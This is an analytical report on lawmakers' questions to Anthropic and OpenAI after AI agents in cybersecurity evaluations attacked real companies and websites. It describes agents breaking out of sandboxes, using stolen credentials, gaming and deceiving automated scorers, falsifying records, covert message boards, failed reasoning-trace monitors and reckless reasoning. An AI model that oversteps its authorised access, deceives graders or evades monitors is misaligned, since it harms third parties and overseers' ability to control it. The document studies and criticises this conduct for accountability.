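Casar complained that Anthropic had not specified which period, models and types of evaluation its search covered. The lawmakers had not asked for this in any of their 17 questions, and the figure of 141,006 does not appear in the August 10 letter. They came closest in question 13, where they asked on what basis Anthropic could assure them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. A good answer would have included the scope of the search, but Casar was wrong to list it as a question he had already asked.

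He also wanted Anthropic to affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, a request that does follow from question 13. This proved to be his best objection, because in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained the January incident. Anthropic did not say which day it made the discovery, so it is unclear whether it knew of the gap when it answered the lawmakers.

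#### Warnings, prompts and money

Casar repeated question 4, on prior warnings, almost word for word. Anthropic probably had something to report, since it wrote on August 31 that it had described motivated reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and risks. The company therefore knew of these tendencies, though describing them isn't the same as warning that a model might attack a real company during a test.

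The complaint about task prompts and reasoning traces matches question 9. Anthropic had summarised its prompts and described parts of the traces in July, and in its answer it again described Mythos 5's reasoning. The lawmakers had said they would accept a detailed description of the traces, so Anthropic did not have to publish them, but they had asked for the prompts and scoring incentives themselves. Apart from the name that one fictional target shared with a real company, it is hard to see what in a prompt could identify a victim.

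Anthropic's failure to explain how Mythos 5 had tried to get money is the hardest to excuse. Question 15 was short and factual, and Anthropic could have answered it from the record of a single run. It did so in September, when it disclosed that the model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency.

#### Escalation rules and remaining unknowns

Casar's complaint about Anthropic's rules for reporting incidents corresponds to question 14. In July, Anthropic had explained whom it notified and when, including the team that runs PyPI. That account shows how Anthropic handled one case, after the fact, but not whether it had any rules. The August 31 post does not show this either, although the new classifiers do at least alert a person.

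He also complained that Anthropic had not fully explained what it still did not know, which was the subject of question 17. Anthropic had partly answered this before he wrote. Its August 31 post listed several things it had yet to establish, including how far the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. Casar cited the post but did not mention this list.

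#### Guarantees and self-improving AI

According to Casar, the answer did not address whether Anthropic would commit to safeguards that guarantee no recurrence, or whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before those safeguards exist. Both points were part of question 7. The August 31 post thoroughly answers other parts of that question, such as how Anthropic would catch incidents as they happen and what it had changed in its work with outside testers, but not these two.

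Anthropic's answer comes closest to addressing the question about self-improving AI in a passage on "pacing", meaning deliberate limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate on this "as soon as possible". This is a position on what all companies should do together, but the lawmakers had asked what Anthropic would do by itself. Anthropic could have answered that question without promising a guarantee.

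### Three new questions

Casar added three sets of questions based on what OpenAI had disclosed since August 10. He used those disclosures as a standard for Anthropic, although he had also sent Altman a follow-up letter that day calling OpenAI's answer insufficient as well (Casar, 2026).

Casar first asked about early signs of trouble. OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between models in late May and that nobody escalated it. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything unusual before July 23, such as unexpected traffic leaving the test environments. He also asked whether the firms had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

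He presented this as a repeat of question 4, but question 4 was about warnings of a risk and did not mention unusual activity or network logs. Questions 6 and 8, on monitoring, come closer. The new version is more useful because someone could check the answer against records. Anthropic's July admission that the two firms could have reviewed "network logs more thoroughly" suggests that at least some of these logs existed. If the logs recorded Claude's connections to real companies in April, the evidence was available for three months and nobody acted on it.

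The second set of questions was about precautions OpenAI had taken. OpenAI had quarantined the research model at the centre of its incident and delayed its largest planned training run while it tested new safeguards. Casar asked what had happened to Anthropic's own research model, whose break-in he dated to June, and whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished its review. The August 31 post partly answers the question about training. Anthropic had restarted most of the reinforcement learning it had paused, and METR's review had not begun, so Anthropic evidently did not intend to wait for METR before resuming that work. It had not disclosed any plan to delay a large training run or a release.

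Finally, Casar asked for a report as thorough as the one OpenAI published on August 26, with a complete timeline, the results of the follow-up experiments and METR's findings in full. He wanted a date for it, but Anthropic had promised only to "share more in the coming weeks". Anthropic could reasonably have committed to publishing its own timeline and results by a set date. It could also have promised not to withhold METR's findings, though it could not guarantee when an independent reviewer would finish.

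## OpenAI's August 26 report and its answer of August 31

OpenAI answered the House Democrats on August 31, a week after their deadline, and relied largely on documents that were already public. The most important had come out on August 26, when OpenAI published a post and a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its joint investigation with Redwood Research.

### OpenAI's account of the incident

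The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out through Artifactory, the JFrog software that ran OpenAI's internal package server. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but it had given them a shared login to this server. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. On May 26, agents used tips from the board to exploit a flaw in Artifactory and get past OpenAI's block on internet access for the first time.

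In its technical report, OpenAI described three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face when its staff saw signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Nobody passed this on to the people who would later handle the incident.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
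- On July 5, after heavy use by agents had crashed Artifactory, another alert led responders to evidence that an intruder had taken full control of it. This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. That may be true, but OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the company failed to pass the information on. OpenAI partly conceded this when it wrote in the post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it changed "should" to "could".

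The technical report also gives most of the dates the lawmakers requested. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials their owners had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI did, which answers one of the lawmakers' questions.

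#### The attack on OpenAI's own network

After July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of connected machines. An alert that day finally prompted OpenAI to stop the evaluations. Also that day, a different unreleased model used secrets left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of Artifactory. OpenAI said this model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next major release, but had different training in the later stages.

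The lawmakers had asked whether OpenAI's forthcoming models came from the same family as those in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That is consistent with the technical report, since the model described there attacked OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI did not mention that this close relative of Astra had misbehaved in much the same way. Casar did not mention it in his reply.

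#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI partly blamed the test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the board.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. It found that complex cheating and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common over the run. The model had sometimes received a reward for the cheating, which would have encouraged more of it. Anthropic had a similar hypothesis about its own models, but OpenAI had better evidence because it could see the behaviour increase in the training of the model responsible.

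The attack was also unnecessary, even for cheating. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted the answers.

OpenAI already used programs to check models' reasoning traces for misconduct in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if it leads someone to stop the run, and the alert on June 27 had not led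 anyone to do so.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provided an outside check on OpenAI's account of part of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits between July 29 and August 16. Casar called this "supervised access".

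OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period to start on June 26, when it said agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, and to end on July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place.

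Those dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face alone, but they exclude the first breach of the internet boundary, the warning signs in late May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. In practice the window was even narrower, because nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) later released a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

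The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. METR's report and OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including reasoning traces, and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They could not run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

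Casar was right that the investigators did not have all the models' output, but this was a smaller problem than the dates. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they ended up with slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between July 7 and July 13. Some messages had gone through other channels, and many transcripts had small pieces missing.

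The volume of material caused more serious problems. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had AI agents search and summarise them using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators wrote that they had not noticed the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

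The investigators needed AI to cover this much material in six days. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because they could trace messages back to the runs that produced them. Their findings about motives deserve more caution, because they depend on one AI model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting them in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

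#### What they found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments, according to Wijk and colleagues. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, later put the number at about 10,000 in Senate testimony. The other numbers are the same in both accounts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

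An agent with an impossible task posted the board's first request for help on the evening of July 8, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents with more computing budget left began to hand out work to others. Some agents damaged their own chances of passing the test to run experiments that might help the rest.

The investigators disagreed somewhat with OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that most agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, so the safest conclusion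 is that many agents were pursuing both.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. A few refused to take part, and one stopped another from emailing the owner of a private dataset. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

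Many agents also tried to falsify or erase records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified output, all of it from small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet the investigators found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. If they use the same record, agents corrupted a small part of the evidence, which would be a good reason to let outsiders examine the original logs.

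### The letter of August 31

OpenAI's letter referred the lawmakers to the company's August 26 post, its presentation at the Las Vegas security conference, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, according to Casar's reply, which his office published. Casar dated the letter August 31. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), citing Casar's office, reported that OpenAI sent the letter to him and Matsui on September 2. His office released the letter and his reply that day, so the later date probably refers to publication.

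In the letter, OpenAI promised to monitor its AI systems' actions more closely, including the tools they use and the steps they take to complete a task. It said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests and that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". These are the main points in Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), which was based on the letter. OpenAI had already described all three in more detail in its publications of August 26.

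#### Monitoring and internet access

The closer monitoring extends the use of programs that read models' reasoning traces. OpenAI now requires these programs whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in the Astra class, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it requires them whenever the model can use tools for any purpose. This closes the gap that left the ExploitGym agents unmonitored, as long as the traces still reliably show what a model is doing.

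OpenAI also changed how it isolates its tests. It removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had been working and required high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep a program away from the physical machine. Two separate layers of network controls now surround those virtual machines and are meant to keep an agent off the internet even if it breaks through one layer or takes over a shared service. OpenAI had not finished this work by August 26, and some research remained on hold until it could meet the new requirements.

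#### How the shutdown process works

In late August, OpenAI still relied mostly on people to decide whether to shut down a run. A monitoring program flagged suspicious behaviour, and OpenAI aimed to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts paged someone at any hour. Responders could end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert was false.

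The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. It would probably have changed what happened on June 27, when responders confirmed that the suspicious activity was real but let the evaluation continue. However, the June 27 alert came from an ordinary network security tool, and OpenAI described the rule as part of its system for monitoring reasoning traces. OpenAI was still working out which other security signals should trigger a similar response.

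Half an hour is also a long time for agents that work this fast. According to OpenAI's timeline, on July 11 the agents were sharing working credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine. If the notification and the decision had each taken the full half hour, the response would have come too late to prevent the sharing. The process can work only if it catches agents earlier, for instance when they first set up a message board.

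OpenAI was therefore working on ways to remove the delay. One system would end an evaluation if nobody responded to a page within a short time. Another would let staff stop every run of a certain kind across the company at once. The eventual goal was a fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. OpenAI gave no dates for these changes and did not specify which alerts would count as severe enough.

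OpenAI's system would leave the decision to shut down a dangerous model with OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill still before the House, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut one down.

### Casar's reply and the missing logs

Casar found OpenAI's answer insufficient too. In his follow-up letter of September 2, he gave the company the same September 15 deadline as Anthropic and asked it to release its future findings. He drew heavily on the August 26 reports, mostly accurately. His one imprecise claim was that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after both the June 27 and July 5 alerts. After the second alert, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations and rebuilt the compromised server before it resumed testing, though the restart still went badly wrong.

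His main complaint was again about the logs, which OpenAI had not released. Neither he nor Reuters reported any reason from OpenAI for withholding them. The closest thing to a reason is in the METR report. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public one and removed some figures. These were conditions on METR's publication, though, and not an explanation to Congress.

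A better reason not to publish everything is that the logs contain stolen credentials, private data from Hugging Face and detailed instructions for breaking into real systems. But OpenAI had already collected more than a thousand transcripts and shown them to outsiders, so it could have offered lawmakers or their staff similar access. It could also have published a few redacted runs. Casar was right that letting chosen investigators read the logs is not the same as releasing them, but he did not propose a compromise here or in Anthropic's case.

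### The nine matters Casar listed as unanswered

Casar listed nine matters from his August 10 letter that he considered unanswered. OpenAI's documents and the METR report partly cover most of them. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published the original questions, which are often more specific than his summary.

#### Unauthorised actions

The lawmakers had asked roughly how many times the models, or others in the same family, had reached the open internet without permission from a training or evaluation environment. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its letter, but did not describe or count it. The technical report describes some of this activity in several dated episodes, beginning on May 26, but gives no total. In one episode, agents built their own relay on Hugging Face's website to reach other sites.

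Casar also repeated the request for a count of unauthorised actions over the past year. The August 26 documents contain examples from training, such as an agent that gave itself full control of a machine to change the time on a social media post. They also chart how often such behaviour occurred during one training run. They do not include an annual count, and OpenAI did not provide one for its everyday internal work.

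OpenAI could probably have answered both questions better. It had reviewed millions of past runs for misbehaviour and had monitored most of its internal coding agents before the incident, so it could have given an estimate and explained what it might miss. Anthropic had a better excuse because its monitoring of internal work was newer.

Another question was whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action by these models, and how it knew. The public reports explain which records OpenAI and the investigators searched and how, but OpenAI did not claim to have found everything. Casar pointed out that METR had left open whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigators had listed this among the topics outside their investigation, so the lack of an answer is not evidence either way.

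#### Disconnected monitoring

Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" the cases of disconnected monitoring that Reuters had reported in July. The August 26 reports do not do so either. The monitors missing from the ExploitGym evaluations are a separate matter, because they were never switched on, rather than disconnected by a person or a model. The allegation therefore remained as uncertain as in July, although OpenAI could have settled it with a short denial if it was false.

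#### The Preparedness Framework

The public reports contain almost nothing about how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that an internal group of safety leaders oversees the policy, but did not give the research model's risk level or the date of any decision about it.

According to the reports, the agents lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its public products, as well as the filters it had already admitted switching off. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that restoring the product's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. That is encouraging for the products, but it makes the classification more important. OpenAI broke its own rules if the policy required comparable protection for internal tests of a model this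 capable. Otherwise, the rules were too weak.

#### Prompts and scoring

Casar was right that both reports describe the task prompt and scoring incentives without releasing them, but the descriptions are still useful. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to attack its target using only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. One agent wrote in its reasoning trace, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The attack therefore can't be blamed on a lack of instructions, which was one of the weaknesses in Anthropic's tests.

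The incentives were less consistent, since OpenAI's scorer did not enforce that warning. The exact wording would show how clearly OpenAI had forbidden contact with outside systems. ExploitGym's paper and code are already public, so releasing at least one sample prompt seems unlikely to do much harm.

#### Government agencies

According to Casar, OpenAI's letter did not name any law enforcement or government agency with which the company had shared information about the incident. The public reports cover only OpenAI's contact with other companies. It informed Hugging Face on July 20, reported flaws in Artifactory to JFrog, and helped test the fixes. This partly answers the lawmakers' wider question, which also covered affected parties and internal rules for reporting incidents. But the lawmakers could not tell whether OpenAI had gone to the authorities itself or had left that to Hugging Face,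 which had called the FBI before it knew who was responsible.

#### Stolen credentials and data

Casar asked what had happened to the credentials and data the models took. OpenAI's technical report is fairly thorough about where they first went. Agents posted credentials on the message board, stored files in a stranger's account on an outside service and copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face. In one case they encrypted a private archive and uploaded it in five parts. OpenAI later preserved the files in the outside account as evidence and removed the public copies from that account.

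OpenAI did not explain what it had kept or for how long. It must have kept some of the material, because on July 20 it saved a copy of the message board where agents had shared private records from Hugging Face. It also did not establish whether anyone else had downloaded private data while the data was publicly available, which may matter most to the people whose data the agents took.

#### Guarantees and self-improving AI

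The last item on Casar's list combined two requests he had repeated to Anthropic, about guaranteed safeguards and self-improving AI. He said the letter addressed neither. OpenAI's August 26 post did not offer a guarantee either, saying only that preventing future incidents would "require sustained investment".

In the post, OpenAI partly answered the second request. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave. This was a real sacrifice and a more concrete step than Anthropic had announced. But it applied only to particular training runs, and OpenAI alone would decide when the evidence was good enough to resume. OpenAI made no commitment about research on self-improving AI.

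## What the companies disclosed after Casar's second letters

Casar's second letters set a September 15 deadline, but no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic has become public. The companies may have replied privately, since they don't have to publish their letters to Congress, and the August answers became public through Casar's office. Several of his questions did get public answers in September, some of them in a long technical assessment from Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed information piecemeal, usually after journalists or outside researchers had found something.

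### Question 16 and what Claude believed

Anthropic had said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The House Democrats challenged this view in question 16 because the published evidence seemed to come only from the models' reasoning traces. Anthropic replied on August 24 that it was running experiments, and Casar objected that it had shared few of the results.

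By September 10, Anthropic had published those results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and withdrawn the July classification. It wrote that it should have "avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements, which in effect concedes the lawmakers' objection. It now judged the models' conduct misaligned in showing biased reasoning (its new name for motivated reasoning) and recklessness, both of which it had tentatively described on August 31.

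#### The experiments on Mythos 5

Anthropic concentrated on the run in which Mythos 5 published its booby-trapped package. Its researchers first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model's tools had returned during the attack, without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be likely signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly labelled only three of them, about 1%, as real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the real internet when it had no task to finish.

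The researchers then went back to two points in the transcript, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they edited the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more fake, for instance by adding details of a genuine or fake security certificate, and let the model continue for five turns.

At the second point, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the registry was real "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless".

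The lawmakers had suggested this counterfactual re-run, and its result counts against the July explanation, because the model's stated belief changed but its conduct did not. But in another version of the experiment, the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its view of its surroundings therefore did affect its conduct, but only once the evidence left no room for doubt. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission, which fits recklessness better than an honest mistake.

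Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when it was promised that its answer was a private note. Anthropic considered this a small effect and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

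The lawmakers had also asked about tools that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used one that turns it into written explanations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool found an internal signal that the environment was real. The tool can invent explanations, so Anthropic was right to treat this evidence as weak.

The altered transcripts have limits too. A second AI model supplied the responses to the model's later actions, and each test began partway through a run, with the model's earlier actions already in place. Those earlier turns also affected what the model did next. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had followed. Anthropic's new rules for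 outside testers require prompts that state which targets are allowed. Such a prompt might keep a model from starting on other targets, but these results give little reason to expect that it would still restrain the model hundreds of actions later.

#### The other two models

The July explanation holds up better for the other models. Opus 4.7 did not justify its attack by treating it as a simulation. When Anthropic asked it at points throughout the hacking whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, usually because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system.

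This also largely clears up the July report's inconsistency about how many of the four Opus 4.7 runs followed this reasoning. Anthropic now wrote that all four mistook the real company for the target, though it studied only the most aggressive run in depth.

Opus 4.7 responded much more to signs that access was forbidden than to signs that the target was real. A domain record for a business several years old made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access cut the share of re-runs in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions involved reading rather than tampering. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the behavior completely. Anthropic's failure to set limits in its prompts therefore explains much of what the model did, although a careful model would have asked for permission.

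The internal research model had been the most reassuring case in July because it stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic restarted it from that moment many times and found that it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome was probably lucky. Anthropic pointed out that even a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run, but this is true only if each decision is fairly independent of the last. A different experiment was more encouraging. When Anthropic gave the model a legitimate way to abandon a broken task, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down.

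### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first search had missed the January incident because it relied on AI agents to find the relevant runs. The model in that incident was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the test belonged to the same outside partner.

The model accidentally broke the exercise by giving its target the same network address as another machine. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to stop seven more times. It then found a stranger's machine, took a password from a file there and gained administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

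Anthropic was less worried about this case than the others because the model had tried to stop. The model's judgement may well have been better, but it still almost never considered that its victim might have nothing to do with the exercise. The case also reflects worse on Anthropic than the July incidents, which the company had mostly attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. This time, Anthropic's own software kept the model working after the model had tried to quit.

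The discovery also prompted a far larger search. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. In question 13, the lawmakers had asked for a basis for saying that no comparable incident remains hidden, and this search provides a much better one. It doesn't answer question 10, on the number of unauthorised actions over the past year. A model that changes its own permissions inside the company may leave no sign of internet access, and finding nothing else as severe doesn't show how many lesser cases there were.

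### Training, safeguards and the METR review

Anthropic also disclosed, without being asked, that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

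It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, against 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). This disclosure identifies a decision that probably made the model worse, but it is at most a partial answer to question 4, on prior warnings, because a small dip in test scores gives little warning of a break-in.

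The assessment also provides some support for Anthropic's August 24 assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic ran the three transcripts through the classifiers it uses on its public models and found that they would have blocked all three. They triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped the legitimate test as well as the misconduct. When the classifiers scored only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript.

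A monitor that reviews records after the fact did much worse on Mythos 5. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning trace led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This result should concern OpenAI too, since its main remedy after the Hugging Face incident was to have programs read its models' reasoning.

Newer models performed better, but still poorly, in Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly describing the environment as simulated. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how often any of them would attack a real company.

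Casar had asked for the logs and for METR's findings in full. Anthropic released one transcript, from the Mythos 5 run, which let outsiders check part of its account. It had also signed an extendable eight-week agreement with METR. METR would get transcripts from outside the incident period and could talk to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. As written, these terms are considerably more generous than the six days and narrow window that METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. Anthropic did not commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

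### OpenAI's agents on public websites

On September 4, a group of independent researchers and Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board from mid-May. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This may have been part of the May and June activity that OpenAI had mentioned in a footnote to its August 31 letter.

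OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wiki sites this way. Its officials had learned of the German case weeks before and kept it quiet, Satter of Reuters reported. If so, they knew about it when the company wrote to the lawmakers. Reuters also reported, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. The company also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

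That is a fair defence of the August 26 report but not of the August 31 letter. The researchers believed the wiki agents had permission to read the web but not to post on it. If the researchers were right, the wiki activity was what the lawmakers had asked OpenAI to count in question 13.

#### More sites

Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that by September 9, six groups of investigators had found more than ten additional sites. Andrew Yoon of the California nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and the group behind the German discovery counted 23. The investigators matched usernames and strings of text across sites, and traced some activity to Microsoft servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters could not verify every claim, so the exact count is uncertain, but the groups agreed on a core set of sites.

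Some old wikis accept an edit through an unusual command, so an agent that could supposedly only read pages could still leave a note. Several notes were about the same obscure research task, on cancer statistics in Iowa. As Reuters acknowledged, most of this was closer to spam than to hacking, but the operator of the German wiki spent hours cleaning up.

Some agents also used other people's credentials. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the web for exposed access keys and using them to download crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that nobody had broken into a private FBI database. But question 13 explicitly included credentials that nobody had issued to the model, so these cases belonged in OpenAI's count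 too.

#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI explained in a post on X why it had stayed silent. It had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in publications about its models, SiliconANGLE reported. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because it compromised both companies' systems. OpenAI saw the wiki activity as more of the misalignment it had already documented in its internal coding agents.

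This is the clearest public account of how OpenAI decided what to report, the subject of question 21. The method is a poor one because it depends on how the company classifies a model's behaviour and ignores the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the wikis, told Reuters that he received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. European rules might not have forced an earlier disclosure. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki activity does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

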